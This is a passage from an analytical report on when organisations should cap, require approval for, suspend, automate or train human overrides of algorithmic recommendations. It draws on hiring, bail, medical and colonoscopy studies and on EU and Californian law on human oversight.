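*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for restricting only the people who override most often. It covers 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire against the rating.

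The test contained useful information. Introducing it increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 25%. That mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training.

Once the test was in use, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a higher rating went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies to get an exception rate, which averaged 22%.

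Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter job tenure, even when comparing managers at the same location.

To check whether frequent overriders had weak green applicants to choose from, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but who started work in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though chance could explain this gap. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Managers weren't trading tenure for productivity either, since the researchers found no sizeable increase in output per hour at the firms that measured it.

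The study's data do not include job offers, which is a significant gap. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, this would look like an exception. The main result held when the researchers considered only applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this error is less likely. But the firms did not assign exception rates at random, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had limited exceptions.

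Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms may want to limit discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions. They also warn that limits could demoralise managers and do harm where a manager has valuable private information. The results support capping overrides more than suspending frequent overriders. A cap mainly restricts the people who override most, but still lets them make the exceptions they feel most strongly about.

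### Suspending override rights

Suspension is the most drastic person-specific rule because it removes all of a person's overrides. In the two-person office, suspending the unskilled person leaves the skilled person's full gain of 140, while suspending the skilled person by mistake leaves only the unskilled person's loss of 100.

The table compares suspension with the other policies when the office suspects one of the two of being unskilled:

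| Policy | Net gain if the suspicion is right | Net gain if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | 40 | 40 |
| No overrides for either person | 0 | 0 |
| Cap both at 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Cap only the suspect at 20 | 120 | 0 |
| Suspend the suspect | 140 | −100 |

If the suspicion is right with probability $q$, suspension has an expected gain of

$$140q - 100(1-q) = 240q - 100.$$

This is greater than the 80 from capping both people only if $q$ is above 75%. Suppose two judges have 600 cases each and each judge's score has a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example on noisy records. If their true scores differed by about 1.5 points, picking the one with the worse measured score would be right 75% of the time.

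Capping only the suspect has an expected gain of $120q$, which is better than capping both people once the office is more than 67% sure. Suspension is the best of the three only above 83%. An office that is gathering evidence about someone could therefore start with a general cap, tighten it for that person as the evidence grows, and suspend him only when the evidence is strong.

These thresholds depend on how much the skilled person's minor overrides are worth. If they were worth nothing, suspending the right person would gain only 100, and the office would need to be 90% sure before preferring suspension to a cap on both. If the skilled person were bad at choosing which overrides to keep, the cap would be worth less and weaker evidence would justify suspension.

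Suspending a worker's right to override also removes a check on software faults, so she should still be able to send a case to a colleague if she thinks the data are wrong.

A suspended decision-maker should also keep recording what she would have decided, so that the organisation can tell whether her judgement has improved. In bail, when the algorithm releases somebody a suspended judge would have jailed, the court finds out whether he commits misconduct, which it could not have learned if she had been free to jail him. The court does not find out how the people she would have released would have behaved if the algorithm detains them. Her record during suspension can therefore show whether her harsh overrides have improved, but not whether her lenient ones have.

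## Improving override skill

Caps, approval and suspension limit the harm that weak decision-makers do, but they don't make anyone better at judging cases. A court that knew what its better judges do differently could try teaching it to the rest. Angelova and colleagues looked for those differences between the 19 judges they labelled high-skill and the 43 they labelled low-skill. The high-skill judges do better than the low-skill ones, but most of them probably still do worse than the algorithm. The results are correlations, so a habit that better judges share may not be what makes them better, and the researchers didn't test any training.

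### What the better judges do differently

The two groups treat the algorithm's own inputs almost identically. They override about equally often and at the same risk scores. At a given score, both are about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone already on probation or parole, and about 2.5 points more likely to release someone facing a drug charge. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the 12 inputs the researchers checked.

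They then built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from those facts, and used it to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had followed their own usual pattern in every case. The low-skill judges' actual rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. If they had followed their usual pattern, the gap would have been only 0.7 points, or 1.0 with some private information added to the model (standard error 0.6). Most of their shortfall therefore came from treating similar defendants differently, in ways the model could not predict. The high-skill judges did better than their usual pattern, and Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that these judges use private information well.

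Luck explains some of this, as it does for the groups' average scores. The rough correction from the earlier worked example lowers the low-skill group's score from +3.5 to about +3.1, so most of its inconsistency remains. The high-skill group's corrected score is about zero, which is close to its usual pattern. The evidence that weaker judges add noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that the high-skill group as a whole adds useful knowledge.

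Some private information appears in the pretrial report, so the researchers could measure how each group used it. The table shows how each fact changed a defendant's chance of release, in percentage points, compared with similar defendants at the same score:

| Fact in the report | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 | 0.07 |
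| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 | 0.02 |
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 | 0.03 |
| Any aggravating factor | −0.5 | +2.3 | 0.03 |
| Homeless | −11.8 | −13.6 | 0.46 |
| Officer recommended an override | −21.1 | −23.8 | 0.17 |

The researchers say, without reporting figures, that a missing phone number and an out-of-state address do little to predict misconduct, while violent charges and aggravating factors do. The low-skill judges gave more weight to the phone number and address, and less to the charges and aggravating factors. But only 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address and only 8% had no phone number, so the extra weight low-skill judges gave these two facts would change about four decisions in 1,000, far too few to explain a gap of several points.

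The groups also differed in the conditions they attached to release. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail (standard error 5.0), and their results were particularly poor when they did. The report contains nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant can pay it. High-skill judges more often required supervision (by 12.8 points), drug or alcohol treatment (9.3 points) or no contact with the victim (7.2 points).

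Supervision and treatment may prevent misconduct. If so, some of what looks like skill at choosing whom to release is the effect of better help after release. A court could then get the same benefit under any override policy, including full automation, by improving its release conditions.

Judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.2), while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10.0 points for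 non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that the extra detentions had no benefit.

Finally, 28 of the judges rated how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to impose money bail. High-skill judges were 16.4 percentage points more likely to give above-average weight to factors such as mental health, substance abuse and finances (standard error 8.1). They were 19 points less likely to do so for race and gender (standard error 9.8), and most of that difference came from race. With so few judges, both differences are barely distinguishable from chance. People also may not describe their own reasoning accurately, especially about race.

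### What a court could try

The most direct way to improve override skill is to teach judges which facts matter. Angelova and colleagues suggest instructing them to ignore race and to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. The second instruction would also require changing the report judges receive, which could include a line on income.

Training in overrides has to be about particular facts. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work by Balakrishnan and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was valuable and too little when it was not. Telling everybody to trust the algorithm more would reduce the second error but increase the first.

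Teaching the right weights would still leave most of the inconsistency. A low-skill judge who became perfectly consistent but kept looking at the same things would make up most of her shortfall and still do about a point worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Satopää and others on a government-funded forecasting tournament, where interventions improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, not by adding information or correcting bias. Those forecasters were predicting world events without a recommendation to override, so the comparison is loose and any gain for judges may differ in size. Still, it suggests practising consistency, for example by giving a judge the same disguised file twice and showing her both decisions.

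After a shocking case, a court could send the judge's harsh overrides to a colleague for the next few shifts, since the extra detentions were mostly of people the algorithm recommended releasing. This would be more practical than having the judge pause before making further decisions, because the next defendant would wait in jail. A short pause would also end too soon, since the fall in releases was largest in the second shift after the event and lasted until about the fourth.

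Finally, the court could add useful private information to the algorithm, which Angelova and colleagues also recommend. This would help every defendant, whichever judge hears the case. But the facts in the table explain little of the difference between the groups, so adding them would probably not reproduce whatever the best judges know. The court would first have to record more of what those judges notice.

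### Feedback when half the outcomes are missing

Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly showing judges the private characteristics of people they released who went on to commit misconduct. Judges would also need to see the same information for people who didn't, because the failures alone could mislead them. Suppose a judge releases 500 people, of whom 80 commit misconduct, and that 8 of those 80 and 42 of the other 420 had no phone number. The misconduct rate is 16% with or without a phone number, so a missing number doesn't help predict misconduct. A judge who saw only the 80 failures might still take the 8 missing numbers as a warning sign.

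A judge gets no feedback on the people she detains. If she wrongly believes that defendants from out of state are dangerous and detains them all, no outcome can prove her wrong. She does learn of her mistaken releases, so ordinary feedback will tend to make her harsher.

Even a judge who releases most defendants with an out-of-state address will learn slowly from her own cases. In 600 cases, she would see about 18 of them. If she released 15 and their true misconduct rate was 14%, she should expect about two to commit misconduct, but could easily see one or four by chance. The whole court heard roughly 1,100 such cases and released most of those defendants. It therefore makes sense to show judges their colleagues' pooled results, adjusted for selective labels. These results would also give a judge some information about the kinds of people she always detains, provided her colleagues release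 some of them.

Pooled results cover only recorded facts, so they can't show whether a judge is right to react to a defendant's manner if nobody records it. Where a lottery is acceptable, the court could carry out some randomly chosen recommendations from the algorithm despite the judge's override, which would give her feedback on her own judgement.

### Trials of feedback, training and incentives

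Prompt feedback on every case can make a large difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer in one version and for the wrong answer in another. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned to distinguish reliable from unreliable advice.

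Learning to reject advice from an assistant that is always wrong is easier than learning to override well, because people soon notice that the assistant is wrong. A good risk score is usually right, so the person has to spot the exceptions. The 123 participants in the main feedback experiment were psychology undergraduates, and five conversations in one session can't show whether the learning lasts.

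Explaining the software beforehand has had mixed results. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI system in a simulated surveillance mission. One group first read documentation about the system, another practised with it, and a third had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed good strategies sooner than the third. Those who had read the documentation were fastest, but it also made them too cautious to score highly. The most useful information concerned how the system made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration.

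Changing what people see on screen is an alternative to training them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials. When they saw only its overall advice, they correctly followed or rejected it 61.8% of the time. This rose to 63.1% with separate advice for each type of input, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with both. Even then, they did worse than somebody who followed the AI every time, who would have scored 75%. When participants overrode the AI, they rejected correct advice about two-thirds of the time, only slightly better than the three-quarters expected from overriding at random.

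Incentives matter too, including some that an employer never intended. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on how workers' concern for their image affects their use of AI recommendations. The treated workers relied on the AI less than the control group did, by an amount equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations the control group had accepted. If caseworkers think that following the software makes them look lazy or replaceable, they may override it to protect their reputation, and teaching them about risk factors won't stop that.

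Paying people for accuracy doesn't guarantee good overrides either. The fact-checkers in the selective-automation experiment earned money for each correct answer but still overrode confident predictions too often. They all had the same incentive, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

### Knowing a rule and following it

A court might assume that judges override a good algorithm because they don't understand it. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, tested a similar idea in medicine. They used US Veterans Health Administration records covering nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, which greatly raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners reduce that risk but can cause life-threatening bleeding, so doctors need to give them to the patients who will benefit most.

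The CHADS2 score helps doctors choose a treatment. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. From 2006, professional guidelines recommended basing treatment decisions on this score. The researchers searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score and took that date as when the doctor became aware of it.

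Before that date, doctors treated about half of their patients, with little regard to the score. Afterwards, the share of low-risk patients prescribed blood thinners fell by 4.9 percentage points, and the share of high-risk patients prescribed them rose by 1.6 points. But doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases. Awareness of the guideline did not make them less responsive to relevant facts outside the score, a reasonable worry when teaching people a simple rule.

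Departing from the guideline could still have been wise if the doctors knew something it left out. To check, Abaluck and colleagues used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much different kinds of patient benefit from treatment. Most departures did not match those differences, and the doctors allocated treatment about as well as a random rule would have. The researchers then simulated three changes:

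| Change | Strokes prevented per bleed caused, compared with actual practice |
|---|---|
| Every doctor becomes aware of the score | +1% |
| The same number of treatments, given to patients with the highest scores | +14% |
| Strict adherence to a better guideline based on the trial data | +22% |

The last two figures assume that the trial results apply to these patients and that doctors didn't know anything important that the trial data left out. The researchers tested the second assumption by adding facts such as patients' risk of falling, which explained very little about whom doctors treated. A doctor's first mention of the score is also an imperfect sign of when she learned about it.

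Even so, the gap between 1% and 14% is a strong reason not to rely on an information session. Most of these doctors' departures from the rule were not explained by ignorance of it. Where the same is true of people overriding an algorithm, an organisation needs to change what they do when they disagree with it, through practice, feedback or the limits in the previous section. The simulation does not show how to get doctors to follow the rule.

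### Whether automation erodes skill

Selective automation also complicates training, because people may get worse at difficult cases if they no longer practise on easy ones. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor works.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and others of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

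Loss of skill is only one possible reason detection fell. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have contributed. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres with higher starting rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next even without any loss of skill.

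A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it and after its removal. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
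|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, their detection rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage.

The trial's results don't rule out a modest loss or gain. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2 after removal. The researchers planned for 688 procedures per group in each phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives about 1,370. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. By then, the inexperienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice, which could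 have hidden some loss of skill.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. An office with selective automation is closer to the Polish situation, because its staff still decide some cases themselves. Its staff may be at greater risk, because the colonoscopy doctors examined every patient, whereas office staff never see the automated cases. If software decided 86% of cases, as in the calculation for the strongest fact-checking model, somebody who used to decide 600 cases a year would decide 84.

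These studies give little reason to expect that using AI will by itself train the least skilled people. Of the seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors, the two with the lowest starting rates improved by only about 5 points and 1 point while using the software, compared with almost 8 for the group. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which, after AI was introduced, doctors with high detection rates learned faster in procedures done without it, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

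An organisation that automates most of its cases can protect staff skill by giving staff regular practice on ordinary cases, either live or from closed files. It should measure their unaided performance before automation begins so that it has a baseline for later results. Detecting a fall from about 30% to 25% takes well over 1,000 cases in each period, so most organisations can monitor this for a whole office but not for each person.

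## What the law and fairness allow

Training raises few legal problems, because everyone keeps the right to override. Automation, caps, approval rules and suspension all take that right away in at least some cases. Several laws require a human who can overrule the computer when a decision seriously affects a person. Stock orders don't affect anyone this seriously, so a retailer can automate them or cap its workers' overrides without breaking these laws.

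### The main rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A separate EU directive places similar restrictions on police and other criminal law enforcement agencies.

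According to regulators, adding a token human does not avoid Article 22. Ben Green's survey of oversight rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes European guidance that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice has also read the article broadly. It held in *SCHUFA*, a case described in Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The ruling concerned scores on which lenders rely heavily, so a lender whose staff nearly always follow the score may not escape Article 22 by having them sign the decision letters.

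The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package tracked in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the change would abandon the article's basic form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a compromise text among national governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The package could still change, so anyone relying on Article 22 should check its current wording.

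Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

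These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields affected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices.

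Baum and Laux distinguish a gate, a person without whom no decision can happen, from a switch, a person who can step in while the system otherwise runs by itself. The natural reading of Article 22 of the GDPR requires a gate, while they read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch. A gate who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking offers no protection, so a well-prepared supervisor who sees only some cases may offer more.

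Canada's rule for federal agencies is stricter than either. For decisions with a high or very high impact, the 2021 version of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Green quotes, requires points during the process at which a person can intervene, and a person must make the final decision. On that wording, an agency could not automate such a decision and offer only an appeal.

California's new law is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or firing someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate it, for example with performance reviews or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not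 use it. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law does not cover hiring or promotion, which a bill vetoed in 2025 would have covered, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The closest rulings for American criminal courts in Green's survey concern sentencing. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana allowed judges to use risk scores because the judges kept discretion over how much weight to give them. Neither ruling decided whether a court could require its judges to follow the scores, but a court that did so could not rely on the reasoning in either.

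### Who can still override

The law on full automation is fairly clear, but none of the rules above mentions override caps or employees without override rights. The other entries in this table are therefore inferences from the rules' wording. The test is whether anyone can still change the outcome in a particular case.

| Policy | Who can override a given case | Significant decisions about people in the EU |
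|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nobody | Lawful only under an exception (settled) |
| Cap, no overrides left | Nobody | Probably the same as full automation |
| Cap, with further requests going to a supervisor | The worker, then the supervisor | Probably lawful |
| Supervisor's approval for every override | The supervisor | Probably lawful if the review is genuine |
| Named employee without override rights, working alone | Nobody | Probably the same as full automation |
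| The same employee, with a colleague who reviews her cases | The colleague | Probably lawful if the review is genuine |

**Full automation.** A lender that qualifies for the contract exception could automate every loan decision, as long as rejected applicants can get a human review. From December 2027 it would also need trained staff who can intervene and stop the system. Selective automation, where people decide the difficult cases, also needs an exception, because Article 22 applies separately to each decision the algorithm makes alone. In California, firing people by algorithm alone will be unlawful from July 2027.

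A cap on overrides can treat families unequally. A caseworker limited to two overrides a week may have none left by Friday, yet a family whose file arrives then has the same rights as one whose file arrived on Monday. The difficulty is explicit in Article 14 of the AI Act, which refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation". Capping only the overrides made without approval, and having a supervisor decide any further requests, keeps most of the benefit and ensures that someone can override the output in every case.

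When overrides need a supervisor's approval, the worker can request one but only the supervisor can grant it. She needs enough information and time to judge the requests, and she must sometimes approve them. If she refuses every request by default, the decisions are in effect fully automated and the requests only add paperwork. The worker also has to keep reading the files, since the supervisor sees only the cases in which the worker objects.

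If a named employee has no override rights but still signs the decisions, she is the rubber stamp that regulators warn about. Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a person does not take a system out of that class if she cannot in fact overturn the output. The employee also could not be the overseer under Article 26, because she lacks the authority. A colleague would need the power to overturn the output in all her cases, including those she does not refer, or the people she deals with would have less protection than everyone else.

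SB 947 requires that the human reviewer be able to block a punishment the system supports, but it does not give managers the right to fire someone the system did not flag. An employer could therefore restrict managers' harsh overrides and still allow lenient ones.

### Moving people to other work

An organisation can avoid much of this legal uncertainty by moving someone who overrides badly to different work and giving her cases to a colleague with full override rights, so that every case still has a decision-maker with real power. This also fits Article 26 better than leaving her in place, because an organisation with good evidence that she overrides badly would find it awkward to claim that she is a competent overseer. But the Act sets no measure of competence, and regulators may check only whether she attended the training.

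The drawback of reassignment is that the judge's cases go to colleagues who may not be much better. In the earlier worked example, a judge with a measured score of +5.0 was estimated, after adjustment, to be about 4 points worse than the algorithm, and the average judge was 2.4 points worse. Moving her cases to average colleagues would recover about 1.6 points, while following the algorithm in those cases would recover all 4. Reassignment works well when only a minority of judges override badly. A court in which about 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm can't solve the problem this way, and it may have no power to move a judge at all.

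### Whether oversight duties protect anyone

These rules all require a person who can override the algorithm, but not evidence that the overrides improve decisions. A judge whose decisions are worse than random therefore satisfies Article 22 as fully as the best judge does.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities people mostly lack. People defer to wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and explanations of the algorithm can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to make the opposite error, overriding recommendations to release.

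Green's second argument is that oversight rules lead people to accept bad algorithms. Wisconsin's supreme court worried that risk scores were inaccurate and might threaten due process, but allowed them because judges had discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a score is not allowed to change any decision, there is no reason to use it. He also describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who bought the system escaped blame because a detective had been there to check it.

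Green notes that some regulators treat a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. This common guidance could do direct harm in an office where most people override badly, because managers who followed it would encourage more bad overrides to prove that oversight was real. A low override rate is a reason to check whether staff are reading the files, but a poor reason to set a target for overrides.

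Green proposes that an agency justify its plans before it uses an algorithm. It would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that the algorithm is trustworthy, with stricter standards where errors do more harm. It would also have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the system in the way proposed. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need similar approval from the council before they use surveillance technology.

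Green accepts mainly automated decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. Bail decisions are hard to classify. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge may consider only the risk of misconduct, which is close to the "pure prediction" that Green thinks might suit algorithms. But he also cites critics who consider pretrial risk scores unjust however accurate they become.

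The evidence in earlier sections supports much of Green's first argument as a claim about averages, but not the claim that nobody can oversee an algorithm well. Some bail judges seem to beat the algorithm, and staff at the child-maltreatment hotline caught many of the wrong scores theirs produced. Green briefly mentions the hotline study as an exception. An agency following his proposal should report how much its staff differ, because an average could hide a few people who oversee the system well. It should also be wary of tests with laypeople, since the amateur fact-checkers and the radiologists made different mistakes in weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement.

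Human oversight also serves purposes that a misconduct rate does not measure, such as accountability. A court or a family can demand an explanation from a named official. Goldenfein shows in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that this accountability depends on the official's role, because laws that treat the human as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input in a supply chain each spread liability differently. A suspended employee is no longer the final decision-maker, so if her name stays on the decision, she takes the blame for a choice she could not make, which is Green's complaint about Detroit.

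Contestability is a stronger reply. A defendant may know that his record contains an error or that he has found somewhere to live, but telling someone who can't act on it is pointless. Green objects that a right to review after the decision burdens people who may lack the knowledge or money to use it, and that the harm may occur before anyone responds. That is a good argument for quick reviews that are easy to request. But the reviewer need not be the first decision-maker, so an organisation can assign its most skilled people to reviews.

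The last reply is that algorithms break. When the hotline's software displayed wrong scores, the staff were a partial safeguard. But a fault affects many cases at once, so the best response is usually to stop the system, which one alert person can do. Baum and Laux recommend dividing oversight into layers, with some people watching individual decisions and others, independent of them, watching overall patterns. An employee without override rights could then still report a fault, and someone else could switch the system off.

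Together, these replies justify keeping someone with real power over every case and someone who can stop the system, but not giving every employee the same power to override its decisions.

### Fairness to the people judged

Suppose two defendants have identical reports, but only one appears before a judge who may override the algorithm. The other could reasonably complain that his treatment depends on which judge he was assigned. Defendants could make the same complaint if every judge were free to override, because some judges are harsher or less accurate than others, but a rule that gives only some judges override rights makes part of that difference official policy. The court can answer the complaint by giving every defendant the same access to a judge with override rights, even if that judge is not the one hearing his case.

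Equal procedure is also less valuable if it produces more mistakes. Poor overrides harm defendants as well as the public because, at a fixed release rate, each additional person released who commits misconduct takes the place of someone who would have committed none. The judges in the bail study released about 31,350 people, whose misconduct rate was an estimated 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. If that estimate is right, the judges jailed about 750 people who would have committed no misconduct, and the algorithm would have released them instead of 750 who did.

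In this court, the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so accuracy and racial equality did not generally conflict. But the estimates imply that more than a fifth of judges were less accurate than the algorithm yet had a smaller racial gap, since about a third had a smaller gap and only about a tenth were more accurate. Taking away those judges' override rights would probably reduce misconduct but could widen the racial gap in their courtrooms. A court should therefore estimate the effect on each racial group before it restricts any judge. Estimates for a single judge will be very noisy, so it makes more sense to estimate the combined effect of restricting all the judges the court has in mind.

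### Fairness to the decision-maker

Someone who loses override rights may also lose status, pay or the part of the job she values most, and the records behind the decision can be wrong. The organisation should tell her in advance what it measures and how much evidence it needs before it removes those rights. If it removes them, it should give her written reasons, her score with its margin of error, and a date for review.

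SB 947 is a useful template, and it may apply directly. Its definition of an automated decision system is broad enough to include a score from a statistical model that helps managers make decisions about people, so a measure of override skill seems to fit. The law does not specify whether withdrawing a worker's override rights counts as discipline, but a cautious Californian employer would assume that it does. The employer would then need a person to corroborate the score, perhaps with a blind review of some of the worker's files, and would have to tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the score.

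The employee's right to information under SB 947 is too weak for contesting a skill score. She can ask for a description of her data, whereas earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) tracks, would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of it. She needs the list of cases behind the score so she can point out a wrong outcome or a run of unusually difficult files. The appeal should go to somebody who did not make the original decision.

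European employers may face similar duties. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour. A system that learns which caseworker should get each file would probably qualify, so it would itself need human oversight. The Act probably would not cover a simple table of error rates, because it applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI.

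Judges and doctors also have a claim to professional independence. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that new Californian laws will ensure that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in a patient's care. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that one bill, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace that judgement. A hospital would probably break such a rule if it forbade one doctor to override a diagnostic tool. Limiting the kinds of case she handles would be legally safer, and hospitals already do this when a doctor's results are poor.

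Even scoring judges is sensitive, because a judge who knows that an administrator is scoring her may follow the algorithm to protect her record. It would be safer for a judicial body to hold the scores than for the agency that chose the algorithm, because that agency has an interest in judges agreeing with the algorithm.

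## Comparing automation, constraint and training

A court that is legally free to choose still has to decide whether to automate decisions, restrict its weakest judges or train them. Angelova and colleagues did not compare these policies, so the policy totals below are rough calculations from their group averages.

Among the judges labelled low-skill, misconduct was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's rate. Among those labelled high-skill it was 1.5 points below, and across all judges it was 2.4 points above. If $w$ is the low-skill judges' share of cases, then

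$$3.5w - 1.5(1-w) = 2.4, \qquad w = \frac{3.9}{5.0} = 0.78.$$

The low-skill judges therefore handle about 78% of cases and the high-skill judges 22%. The study's own case counts, 29,946 and 7,909, give almost the same split.

The table applies these figures to 10,000 released defendants. Each number is how many more or fewer defendants commit misconduct than if the algorithm had released the same number of people.

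| Policy | Low-skill judges (7,800 releases) | High-skill judges (2,200 releases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | +273 | −33 | +240 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-skill judges must follow the algorithm | 0 | −33 | −33 |
| Training that works for half the low-skill judges | +78 | −33 | +45 |
| Training that works for all of them | −117 | −33 | −150 |

Restricting the low-skill judges prevents 273 failures compared with free override, and full automation prevents 240 of those 273. As in the earlier example with ten judges, the court needs to identify its good judges only if it wants to prevent the other 33 as well.

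### What training has to achieve

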